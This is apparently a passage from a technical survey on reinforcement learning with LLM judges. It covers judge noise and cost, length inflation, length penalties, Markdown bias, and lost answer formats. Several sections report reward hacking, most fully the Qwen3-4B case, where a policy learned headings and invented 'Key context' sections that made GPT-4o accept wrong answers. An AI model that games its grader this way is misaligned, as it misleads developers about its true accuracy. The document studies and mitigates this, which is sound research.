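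To check repeatability, a developer can have the judge score the same answers several times and compare the variation between repeats with the variation between different answers to the same prompt. If the two are similar, much of each advantage is noise. Averaging four verdicts halves the random error but requires four times as many judge calls. Averaging does not remove consistent biases, such as a preference for long answers, and the repeatability check does not detect them.

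The cost of a training step depends heavily on the kind of verdict. The table assumes 32 prompts per step with eight answers each.

| Verdict | Judge calls per step |
|---|---|
| Overall score or reference check | 256 |
| Comparison of every pair, one order | 896 |
| Comparison of every pair, both orders | 1,792 |
| Rubric with 20 criteria, one call per criterion | 5,120 |

Rubric calls are short, since the judge only answers yes or no. Liu and colleagues report that training with comparisons took roughly six times as long as training with scores. Their best reasoning judge wrote an average of 982 tokens per verdict, or about 250,000 tokens per step of 256 verdicts. They ran this judge on 32 GPUs and trained the policy on another 32. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3.2 GPU-hours per step. A version that reasoned for only 43 tokens used far less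 compute, but policies exploited it sooner and more severely.

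## Answer length: how it shifts and how to control it

Training can lengthen answers, shorten them or leave their length unchanged, depending on the prompts and the scoring method. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied these factors separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts from competition mathematics, from questions with known answers in many fields (mostly science), or from open-ended user requests. Either a reward model scored the whole response or, where the correct answer was known, a checker compared the model's final answer with it. Every run used PPO with no KL penalty and generated one answer per prompt in each of 60 rounds.

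The table gives the median answer length on AlpacaEval, in tokens, and the win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Training prompts and scorer | Median length | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 668 | – | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, checker | 434–440 | 30.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Many fields, checker | 434–440 | 36.4% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
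| Maths, reward model | 400 | 33.2% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Many fields, reward model | 528 | 53.4% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 665 | 68.1% | 54.0% | 76.6% |
| Chat, reward model | 729 | 68.8% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The same reward model produced both the shortest and the longest answers. It cut the median length by 40% with maths prompts and raised it by 9% with chat prompts. The longer answers appeared only on questions that allowed them. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the median stayed between 433 and 557 tokens in every run, close to the starting model's 466.

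Length explains only a small part of the chat-trained model's lead over the model trained on maths with a checker. On AlpacaEval, the lead was 38 points before adjusting for length and 31 points after. Arena-Hard's style control, which statistically removes the effect of length and markdown formatting, lowered the chat-trained model's win rate from 79.4% to 77.0% and the maths model's from 64.2% to 62.8%. The choice of judge mattered more. Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged all these comparisons, and when Yin and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, the lead shrank to 13 points on AlpacaEval (length-controlled) and 8 on Arena-Hard.

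The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, outputs a number and takes no instructions. LLM judges were used only to evaluate the finished models. The experiment therefore shows how a learned preference scorer affects length, and an LLM judge could behave differently, since a developer can give it a rubric or tell it to ignore padding. It is also unclear how much of the extra length was padding. Fein and colleagues found that Skywork reward models picked the correct answer to grade-school problems more often when it was concise. Such a scorer may still favour longer replies to a request for travel advice, because there is more worth saying.

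### Why length moves in different directions

With a checker, the direction follows from the answers the model already writes. All correct answers in a GRPO group have the same advantage, $A_+$, and the advantages in the group sum to zero. If $n_+$ answers are correct, the group's total push on length is

$$\sum_i A_i L_i = n_+A_+\left(\bar L_{\text{correct}} - \bar L_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and the bars mark averages. *Cliff* (2026) derives a result of this kind and concludes that GRPO encourages longer answers only when the correct ones are longer than the wrong ones. (Token averaging can add a push of its own.)

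In many models, wrong answers are longer than correct ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with GRPO. Truncation is one likely reason, because an answer cut off at the token limit has the maximum length and usually contains no final result. This would help to explain why Yin and colleagues' checker runs produced shorter AlpacaEval answers, but those runs used PPO, so the formula applies only loosely.

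A judge's scores work the same way, except that the link between length and score may come from the judge's preference for longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for this with 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a longer version that adds elaboration but no new facts. Three judges preferred the padded version, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where 0 means no preference. The same judges could also detect missing content, choosing a complete answer over a truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases.

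Training with scorers of this sort often makes answers much longer unless length is controlled. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a reward based on human preferences doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company's effort to build its own assistant, reports that Qwen3-8B learned to ask itself further questions and answer them too. In *SERL* (2025), a model judges its own outputs, and without length control its summaries passed 1,000 tokens within a few iterations.

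Training with an LLM judge doesn't always make answers longer. Rao and Callison-Burch's rubric-based judge made Qwen3-4B's answers a third shorter, whereas GPT-5's scores in Feng and colleagues' experiments made answers longer. A developer can get some warning before training by sampling several answers to each prompt, having the judge score them, and checking whether longer answers to the same prompt tend to score higher.

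### How to measure length

The average length can move in the opposite direction from the length of most answers, as in Yin and colleagues' results on Arena-Hard. The last column of the table is calculated from the others, counting each truncated answer as 4,096 tokens, the limit in this test.

| Training | Mean | Median | Share cut off | Mean of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,444 | 613 | 25.6% | 531 |
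| Maths, checker | 861 | 734 | 3.2% | 754 |
| Maths, reward model | 759 | 698 | 1.4% | 712 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 1,005 | 892 | 1.8% | 948 |
| Chat, reward model | 1,062 | 970 | 1.4% | 1,019 |

Training on chat prompts nearly doubled the average length of answers that ended on their own. The mean over all answers still fell by 26%, because a quarter of the starting model's answers had run on until the software cut them off, and training mostly ended this. The averages for finished answers cover different prompts, though, since the starting model's exclude the prompts that made it run on. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt, using only prompts where both finished, avoids this problem.

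The measured change in length also depends on the test. The median answer from the model trained on maths with a checker was shorter than the starting model's on AlpacaEval but longer on Arena-Hard. The two tests have different prompts, and Yin and colleagues sampled tokens on AlpacaEval but always took the most probable token on Arena-Hard. To attribute a change in length to training, a developer has to keep the prompts, sampling settings and token limit the same before and after.

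It helps to report the 10th and 90th percentiles beside the median. If half the answers grow by 300 tokens and half shrink by 300, the mean doesn't change, but the spread probably will. Splitting the results by prompt type shows whether, for example, answers to factual questions got shorter while answers to requests for advice got longer.

Some models write out their reasoning before the answer, and many products hide that reasoning from the user. Suppose a model writes 900 tokens of reasoning and a 100-token answer before training, and 500 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer afterward. Total output has fallen by 30%, which cuts the computing bill, but the user has twice as much to read. Counting reasoning and answer tokens separately shows both changes.

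### Four ways to control length

| Control | How it works | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty near the token limit | Deducts points as an answer approaches the limit | Never affects answers of ordinary length |
| Target tied to a reference | Deducts points when an answer is much longer (or shorter) than a reference | Padding up to the target, or lost detail if the reference is terse |
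| Token budget | Raises the cost of long answers until the average fits a budget | Loses steps that hard questions need |
| Instruction to the judge | Tells the judge to mark down filler | The judge doesn't recognise the filler |

*DAPO* popularised the fixed penalty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) writes a version of it as

$$R_{\text{length}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{L_{\max} - L}{L_{\text{cache}}} - 1,\ -1,\ 0\right)$$

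with $L_{\max}$ at 14,000 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$ at 2,000. An answer of up to 12,000 tokens loses nothing, one of 13,000 loses half a point, and one of 14,000 loses a full point. This is meant for long mathematical reasoning, and even there it did no better than interrupting the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens. A chat answer that grows from 300 tokens to 900 never comes near the penalty. A lower threshold would catch it, but would also catch answers to questions that need 900 tokens.

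### A target tied to a reference answer

Kim, Min and Jung (2026), in *Read Before You Use*, scaled the penalty to each question. They trained versions of Qwen3 that can read images, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about earlier screenshots and conversations. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each answer with a reference and gave it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for correctness. The reward was this mark plus the penalty

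$$-0.5 \times \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ L - 2G)}{2G}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of words in the answer and $G$ the number in the reference. For a reference of 50 words, it works out as follows.

| Words in the answer | Penalty | Reward if the judge gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 0 | 1.00 |
| 150 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 200 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 400 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

A perfect answer of 200 words therefore earns no more than a half-right answer of 100. Between 100 and 200 words, each extra word adds 0.005 to the penalty, which discourages longer answers as long as the judge's score rises by less than that per word. Outside that range, the penalty doesn't change with length. If the judge favors longer answers, they can grow from 50 words to 100 without a penalty, and from 200 to 400 without a larger one.

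The penalty also has a larger effect than its size suggests when the judge's marks tie, as they often will on a five-step scale. Suppose four answers to the same prompt all get full marks, but two are 100 words long and two are 110. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0.95 and 0.95. Because this training divided by the spread of the rewards, the ten-word difference affects the update as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would in a group split evenly between the two.

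Short references cause a different problem. For one of Kim and colleagues' questions, the reference is "Submit the alternate URL." This is four words long, so an answer can have up to eight words before the penalty starts. If the model adds "because the security block prevented the page from loading", the answer has 13 words and loses 0.31. That makes sense for a task that calls for brief factual answers, but the same formula would train an assistant to leave out explanations that people ask for.

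Penalising answers that are too short, as well as those that are too long, stops answers from becoming too terse. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B to write as real users do, and penalises any answer whose length relative to the real user's text falls outside a tolerance band. The penalty is larger for short answers than for long ones, and the total deduction is capped at 0.25 or 0.40, depending on the domain. Chang and colleagues' length reward for how-to procedures was also two-sided, and kept answers close to the reference length. But penalising short answers also rewards padding. If the band starts at 80 words, a model that has said everything useful in 60 has an incentive to add 20 words of filler.

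The shape of the reward also affects how well a model follows length requests. In a comparison published in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained to follow length requests in the prompt. A penalty that grew linearly with the deviation and then levelled off scored highest (0.705) on a pass-or-fail measure of length. A reward that decayed exponentially with distance from the target scored only 0.612 on that measure but brought answers much closer to the requested length. The exponential reward is the better choice when a near miss is acceptable, as it usually is in conversation.

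### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

Subtracting a length penalty favours the shortest answer even when every answer in the group is useless, which is how Yu's policies learned to write almost nothing. Multiplying the judge's score by a factor that shrinks with length avoids this, because an answer that scores 0 still scores 0 however short it is. This method requires scores that are never negative, and many reward models give negative scores. A factor of 0.5 turns a score of −2 into −1, which gives a bad answer a higher reward for being long.

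*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* used a multiplicative penalty to curb its model's habit of answering its own questions. The baseline length for each prompt came from an answer by Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, a much larger model, so nobody had to write references. The KL penalty also had to be raised from 0.001 to 0.01, because with the weaker one rewards kept rising while quality on the company's benchmarks stagnated. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* also rescales rewards, and has perhaps the best result on chat. Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer grew only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. Length rose during training, then fell back.

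*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) applies the length correction later, to the advantages. The quality scores alone determine whether an answer's advantage is positive or negative, and length can only change its size. The correction might cut a good but long-winded answer's advantage from +1.2 to +0.6, so the model learns less from that answer, but training never discourages it outright. One test used a variant that applied the correction to the reward instead, for every answer and relative to the group's average length. At about the same answer length, this variant kept only 60% of the gain in quality. The method covers learned reward models, rubric-based judges and judges that give a direct verdict.

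### A token budget with an adaptive multiplier

A fixed penalty requires someone to guess how heavily to weigh length. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the training process set the weight. The developer chooses only a budget of $B$ tokens for the average answer. An answer of length $L$ with task reward $r$ then earns

$$r - \lambda\,\max\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\ 0\right)$$

and after each batch, with average length $\bar L$, the multiplier $\lambda$ changes by

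$$\Delta\lambda = \eta\,\frac{\bar L - B}{B}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier never falls below zero or rises above a ceiling, $\Lambda$. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and an $\eta$ of 0.01, a batch that averages 3,000 tokens raises $\lambda$ by 0.005. If $\lambda$ has reached 0.3, a 3,000-token answer loses 0.15. Once the average stays below the budget, $\lambda$ drifts back to zero and training continues as ordinary GRPO.

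Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested this on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model that writes long mathematical reasoning. The table gives the share of problems solved on the first attempt. The averages cover four mathematics benchmarks, two of which have their own columns (AIME 2024, a hard competition, and MATH, which is easier).

| Training | Average solved | Average tokens | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
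| None (starting model) | 51.1% | 5,176 | 38.8% | 85.9% |
| GRPO, no budget | 48.4% | 3,484 | 29.6% | 85.3% |
| Budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 34.8% | 85.6% |
| Budget of 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 | 29.6% | 84.4% |
| Budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 | 28.1% | 83.8% |

The budget of 2,000 halved the output and lowered accuracy by less than a point. Tightening it to 1,000 lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points on AIME but only about 2 on MATH, which is consistent with the hard problems needing steps that the model had learned to leave out. AIME has only 30 problems, so its figures are rough. GRPO without a budget also shortened the output by a third and lowered accuracy, possibly because training capped answers at 4,000 tokens, while the test allowed 32,000.

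The formula does not penalize answers within the budget. When a variant also rewarded answers for being below the budget, the model's outputs collapsed to a very short length early in training. The model recovered, but ended up with lower accuracy and longer answers (3,281 tokens on average, against 2,119) than the standard version with the same budget of 1,500.

Moving this method to an LLM judge would take some care. Liu, Zhao and colleagues set the ceiling so that a long correct answer always beats a short wrong one. For rewards of 0 and 1, this requires

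$$\Lambda = \frac{B}{L_{\max} - B}$$

which is 1 for a budget of 2,000 and a limit of 4,000. A judge might score the better of two answers only 0.1 higher. For that answer to stay ahead when it is 4,000 tokens long and the other fits the budget, $\lambda$ has to stay below 0.1, and with so low a ceiling the method may be unable to enforce the budget. The budget is also one average for all prompts. A model that handles both quick factual questions and long drafting tasks could meet it by shortening the drafts. The experiments covered only mathematical reasoning, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues name both limits themselves.

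### When the reward is for length itself

Some developers want longer output, usually because they hope for more reasoning. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model built on Qwen2.5-3B to answer multiple-choice questions about videos, with rewards from programmed rules instead of an LLM judge. Without any reward for length, the model's responses got slightly shorter. Adding a bonus of up to 0.5 that grew with the length of the reasoning made the responses much longer, but the model filled them with meaningless reasoning that did not improve its answers.

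To fix this, they made the effect of length depend on correctness. Longer reasoning increased the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one, so padding raised the expected reward only when the model was likely to be right. Responses kept getting longer under this rule, and Zhang and colleagues report that their quality also improved. However, the rule needs a reliable check of correctness, because with a judge that accepts many wrong answers, it would reward long wrong answers too.

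Rewarding brevity can have equally extreme effects. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sets the target length to that of the shortest correct answer in each group, or to the group's average length if no answer is correct. When a variant used the shortest answer's length instead of the average in groups with no correct answer, training collapsed within 100 steps, even though the reward still included a term for correctness. To use this method with a judge, a developer would have to decide what counts as correct, perhaps any answer that scores close to the best in its group.

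### Telling the judge to mark down padding

Telling the judge to mark down padding requires no reference length and no extra term in the reward. In Kim and colleagues' judge prompt, an answer with all the correct information but unnecessary "fluff" gets 0.75 instead of 1. In principle, the judge can avoid penalizing a long answer if every sentence is useful, which a penalty based on word count cannot do. But the deduction is the same for one unnecessary sentence as for ten, and it depends on the judge noticing them. Kim and colleagues also used the length penalty.

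A developer can test such an instruction with little effort by adding a paragraph of filler to some good answers and checking that the judge's marks go down. Passing this test before training isn't enough, because the policy may later produce kinds of padding that the test didn't include. For example, the model in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* padded its answers with its own questions and answers, which a judge could easily mistake for useful content. Repeating the test during training, with long answers written by the policy, can show whether the judge also marks down the padding that actually occurs.

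## Layout and wording: headings, bullets and lost answer conventions

Layout is easier to monitor than padding, because a short program can count the headings in a batch of answers. Training with a judge can add headings or bullets that nobody asked for. It can also remove answer conventions that users or other software rely on, such as replying with only a date when the question asks for one.

| Feature | How a program can measure it |
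|---|---|
| Headings | Lines that begin with one to six # signs and a space |
| Bullets and numbered lists | Lines that begin with a dash, an asterisk, or a number and a full stop |
| Bold text | Words between pairs of double asterisks |
| Stock section titles | Phrases that recur across unrelated answers, such as "Key context:" |
| Bare answers | Number of words beyond the requested name, date or number |
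| Requested language | Share of the answer's letters in the right script |
| Valid structured output | Whether a parser accepts the text and finds the required fields |

The codes in the top three rows are Markdown, plain-text marks that chat programs turn into headings, bullets and bold type. Longer answers contain more Markdown, so it helps to track the number of bullets per 100 words as well as the share of answers with any. If answers double in length and go from four bullets to eight, the density hasn't changed. The script test needs a language identifier for languages that share a script, such as Hindi and Marathi.

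A fixed list of features will miss some of the ways a policy exploits its judge, so someone still has to read a sample of answers. When Ackermann and colleagues trained policies against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the answers filled up with brackets and invented HTML tags, which none of the counts above covers.

### Format bias in judges and reward models

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) provide much of the early evidence in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took model-written answers with one kind of formatting, removed only that formatting, and had a judge choose between the two versions. With 200 pairs per feature and ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time.

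They also showed that a small amount of data can give a reward model such a preference. They trained a reward model, built on Llama-3-8B, on preference pairs after removing every example with bold text or lists. It chose the version with a list 51.0% of the time. This rose to 77.5% when they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, which made up 0.7% of the data (about 500 pairs at most). Adding the same share of bold-text pairs raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0%.

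Policies trained against the biased reward models used more bold text and more lists. The increase was larger when training kept sampling from the updated policy, as PPO does, than when it used one fixed set of answers. This matches the earlier argument about length, that repeated sampling lets a small preference build up.

Deleting every formatted example from the full preference data removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on a set of hard chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues had more success with a reward model that scores quality and formatting separately. It brought both preferences to within 3 points of an even split without reducing accuracy on the hard comparisons.

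A newer method needs no retraining. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They compared the activity for 500 answers with and without Markdown, picked the ten features that responded most reliably to the formatting, and switched them off during scoring. Across six reward models with 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style and substance favour different answers. The method requires access to the scorer's weights and a suitable autoencoder, so it can't correct a judge that is available only through an API.

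LLM judges vary widely in how strongly they prefer Markdown. *Judging the Judges* measured this with pairs that had the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3-70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%.

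Two annotators are very few, but a much larger set of human votes also suggests a mild preference. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses votes from Compar:IA, a French site for comparing language models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning, after adjustment for the models and other formatting. This would raise an even chance of winning to about 54%. For headings, the increase in odds was 22% when they were considered alone but 9% after adjustment, because headings tend to appear with other formatting. Some extra formatting may therefore please readers, but a judge that picks Markdown nine times out of ten would push a policy much further than that.

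### Qwen3-4B and the "Key context" answers

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a model that exploited a preference nobody had planted, unlike the format bonus in CHERRL. Jinyan Su was comparing combinations of rewards for a different project, using four models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and four mixtures of training tasks, for a total of 16 GRPO runs. One mixture consisted only of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer, and the policy received a reward of 1 if GPT-4o marked its answer correct and 0 otherwise.

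Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA alone behaved normally for about 400 steps. Over the next few hundred steps, the share of its answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose from about 30% to about 95%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that Su had kept out of training, it rose from about 5% to about 95%. Nothing similar happened in the other 15 runs.

Those percentages come from the training curves. Su also tested the models at the end of training on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, and used a program to check whether each answer contained the reference answer or its main words.

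| Model | Training tasks | Marked correct by GPT-4o | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% HotpotQA, 45% maths, 10% unanswerable questions | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% peak, so "95% marked correct, 6.7% actually correct" may combine figures from different stages of the model. In the final figures, GPT-4o accepted 47 of the 150 answers, and about 40 of those did not contain the reference answer. On HotpotQA, it accepted 50.7% of the answers, while 16.0% contained the reference.

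Word matching can miss a correct paraphrase or credit an answer that mentions the right name but asserts a different one. These errors affect every model, though, and only one shows a gap of 25 points. Random variation in the judge doesn't explain the gap either. Over five more rounds of grading, GPT-4o accepted between 32% and 34% of the same SimpleQA answers.

The look of the answers had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. They also had more bold text and bullets, and were much longer. Su attributes the false verdicts to format alone, which goes a little too far, because a "Key context" section also adds text, and a paragraph of plausible background could mislead a judge even in plain prose.

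Only one run in 16 went wrong, which is less surprising than it sounds because four of the runs trained only on mathematics with a program as the checker, leaving 12 that used this judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found that they could predict which flaw a policy exploits first by multiplying how often the untrained policy produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A model that rarely writes a "Key context" section may finish training before it learns to add one for the higher reward.

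### The rewrite test

To find out whether layout could change the verdicts, Su ran a test that any developer with saved answers can repeat:

1. Have the judge grade the saved answers to a fixed set of questions.
2. Ask a language model to add headings, bullets and structure to each answer without changing what it says.
3. Have the same judge grade the rewritten answers with the same instructions.
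4. Compare the share of answers accepted before and after.

A judge that ignores layout should give about the same result both times. Su used GPT-4o as the rewriter, then repeated most of the test with a model labelled "GPT-5 (o3)". All the answers in the table come from versions of Qwen3-4B, and the last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Training tasks | Questions | Accepted before | GPT-4o rewrite | GPT-5 rewrite |
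|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | SimpleQA | 5.3% | +12.0 | +14.7 |
| Maths only | SimpleQA | 3.3% | +11.3 | – |
| Mixture | SimpleQA | 4.7% | +12.0 | +17.3 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | +10.0 | −1.3 |
| None | HotpotQA | 24.0% | +7.3 | +12.0 |
| Mixture | HotpotQA | 24.0% | +12.7 | +15.3 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | −4.0 | −5.3 |

The other models gained between 7 and 17 points. Su says that the HotpotQA-only model's scores barely changed because it had already learned the layout that suited the judge best. This explanation fits three of the model's four results, but with GPT-4o as the rewriter it gained 10 points on SimpleQA, nearly as much as the others. Its losses are also small, at six and eight answers if the HotpotQA sample also has 150 questions.

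### Did the rewriter change the answers?

The test depends on the rewriter leaving the content unchanged. When asked to add structure, GPT-4o could also correct a wrong date or insert a relevant name, because it can supply many facts that a 4-billion-parameter model can't. The stronger rewriter produced larger gains for the untrained and mixed-task models, possibly because its formatting was more persuasive or because it corrected more errors.

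*Judging the Judges* found almost no preference for Markdown in GPT-4o, which gives some reason for suspicion. The two results don't strictly conflict, because choosing between two answers is a different task from comparing one answer with a reference, and a judge could be neutral in one and easily swayed in the other. But if GPT-4o is close to neutral, altered content becomes a more likely explanation for a gain of 12 points.

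Su's own program could help to settle this by counting how many rewritten answers contain the reference answer, but the post doesn't report that number. Before rewriting, 8.0% of the untrained model's SimpleQA answers contained the reference answer, and GPT-4o accepted 17.3% after the rewrite. If the rewritten answers still contain the reference about 8% of the time, the judge probably accepted wrong answers because of their layout. If the figure has risen to 17%, the rewriter was supplying correct answers.

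Removing formatting is safer than adding it, because a program can remove it without changing any words. Sun and colleagues instead had a language model write a Markdown answer and then a plain version with only the markup removed. A program checked that the plain version contained no markup, and a person who audited 50 random pairs found no changes in meaning. Because a sample of 50 can't rule out altered content in up to about 6% of the full set, it would be useful to also have a program compare each pair word by word.

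For Su's model, the most informative version would start from the 47 accepted SimpleQA answers. A program could make two copies of each answer, one with the markup stripped and one with the "Key context" section deleted as well. If GPT-4o rejects the copies that lack only the markup, the headings and bold text were responsible for the original acceptance. If it rejects only the copies that also lack the section, the invented background was responsible.

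Another control is to have the rewriter rephrase each answer as plain prose, so that it can still correct errors but adds no headings. If acceptance also rises by 12 points under this control, layout is not the cause of the rise.

### Why the new judge prompt is not a controlled test

The original judge used a long prompt with worked examples and detailed rules about typos, hedging and numerical tolerance. Su later replaced it with a five-line prompt, and the judge now checks only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. Su has seen no reward hacking in many runs since.

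The short prompt may well be better, but we can't tell from these later runs. Su also lowered the judge's sampling temperature from 0.5 to 0, which makes its verdicts less random, and trained with other combinations of models, data and prompts. Hacking was also rare under the old prompt. If each run with the old judge had a 1 in 12 chance of hacking, ten more runs would all be free of it about 42% of the time, even with the same judge.

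A fair comparison would restart the affected run from a checkpoint, such as step 350, several times with each prompt and keep everything else fixed. Having the new judge grade the answers that the old one wrongly scored highly would take less compute. This would test whether the short prompt prevents this particular error, though a policy might find another one to exploit.

### Evon: correct answers in the wrong form

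Training with a judge's rewards can also make a model stop using an answer format that users need. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon, Gnani.AI's model for English and eight Indian languages. Evon has about 32 billion parameters, so it isn't a small model, although it uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token. The results below come from an experimental branch that Gnani.AI did not release.

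For this branch, Raj and colleagues trained a 26-billion-parameter judge to pick the better of two answers, with no ties allowed. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compared each one with its neighbours in a ring, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed for every pair. After 20 training steps, the policy had gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 8.8 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

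Over the same 20 steps, it lost between 24 and 38 points on four tests of extractive question answering, in which the correct answer is a short span copied from a passage. These tests use F1, which combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

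Suppose a passage gives the opening date of a bridge, and the reference is "12 May 1932".

| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 May 1932" | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| "According to this passage, Mill Bridge first opened on 12 May 1932." | 3/12 | 3/3 | 0.40 |
| "12 May 1923" (wrong) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The full sentence is correct but loses 60 points, and even the wrong date scores higher. Evon's judge-trained policy also wrapped its answers in sentences. They contained the right span about as often as before, but were longer by a median of 9 to 17 tokens, depending on the test. Software that copies such an answer into a date field would fail, though a person reading it would hardly mind the extra words.

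Translation into English became worse in a way that would matter to any reader. When asked to translate from an Indian language, the policy answered in the Latin alphabet only 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often just copied the original text. The reward included a term for consistent script, so such a term does not guarantee that a model will switch languages on request.

A model can lose an answer convention under any reward that doesn't account for it, not only rewards from an LLM judge. Raj and colleagues trained the released version of Evon on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and valid structured output, with no reward for using the requested language. The share of Indian-language extraction questions that it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. During training, English answers happened to earn 0.17 points more on average.

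Answer conventions can also inflate a score. The released version's accuracy on 5,000 mathematics problems rose by about 36 points during reinforcement learning. Raj and colleagues attribute more than 80% of this gain to the model more often putting its final answer in the box that the grader checks.

### Reasoning length and mixed rewards

Evon writes out its reasoning before it answers. The judge received only the answer, so its verdicts did not directly limit the length of the reasoning. Raj and colleagues tried three ways to control that length.

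| Length term | Result |
|---|---|
| Bonus for the shortest reasoning | Average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero |
| Target with penalties on both sides | Reasoning shrank by 60%, and AIME accuracy fell by more than 25 points |
| Penalty only above a generous limit | Adopted, with no loss in judged quality |

With the bonus for short reasoning, the judge's scores kept improving while the reasoning disappeared, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the run was successful. LACONIC's outputs collapsed in a similar way when a variant rewarded answers for being below the budget. In both cases, a penalty that applied only above a limit worked better.

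They also tried to protect other abilities by having programs check the answers to 30% of the prompts, with the judge scoring the rest. This failed because the software, like DAPO, discards groups in which all 16 answers have the same reward. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, that happens with probability

$$p^{16} + (1-p)^{16}$$

which is 44% for a problem that it solves 95% of the time, and under 3% for one that it solves 80% of the time. Between 35% and 49% of the program-checked groups dropped out. The judge's groups all survived, since the forced choice of a winner left no ties, so the intended 70:30 mixture became roughly 80:20.

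### Restoring the conventions by distillation

What worked was distillation, in which one model learns to match another's token probabilities. The teacher was the checkpoint from which judge training had begun, and which still gave bare answers. The judge-trained policy, as the student, wrote its own answers. At each position, training reduced the difference between the teacher's next-token probabilities $p_T$ and the student's $p_S$:

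$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)$$

The left-hand term is large where the student has nearly stopped producing a token that the teacher would often produce, such as the one that ends an answer after the date. The right-hand term is large where the student often produces a token that the teacher rarely would, such as the "According" that opens a full sentence.

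Raj and colleagues also tried averaging the parameters of the two checkpoints, which takes less compute. The table shows what share of the drop in F1 each method recovered.

| Test | F1 points lost | Distillation | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD, English | 38.3 | 75% | 66% |
| XQuAD, Indian languages | 32.8 | 90% | 32% |
| IndicQA | 24.5 | 74% | 21% |
| XorQA, Indian languages | 24.5 | 99% | 46% |

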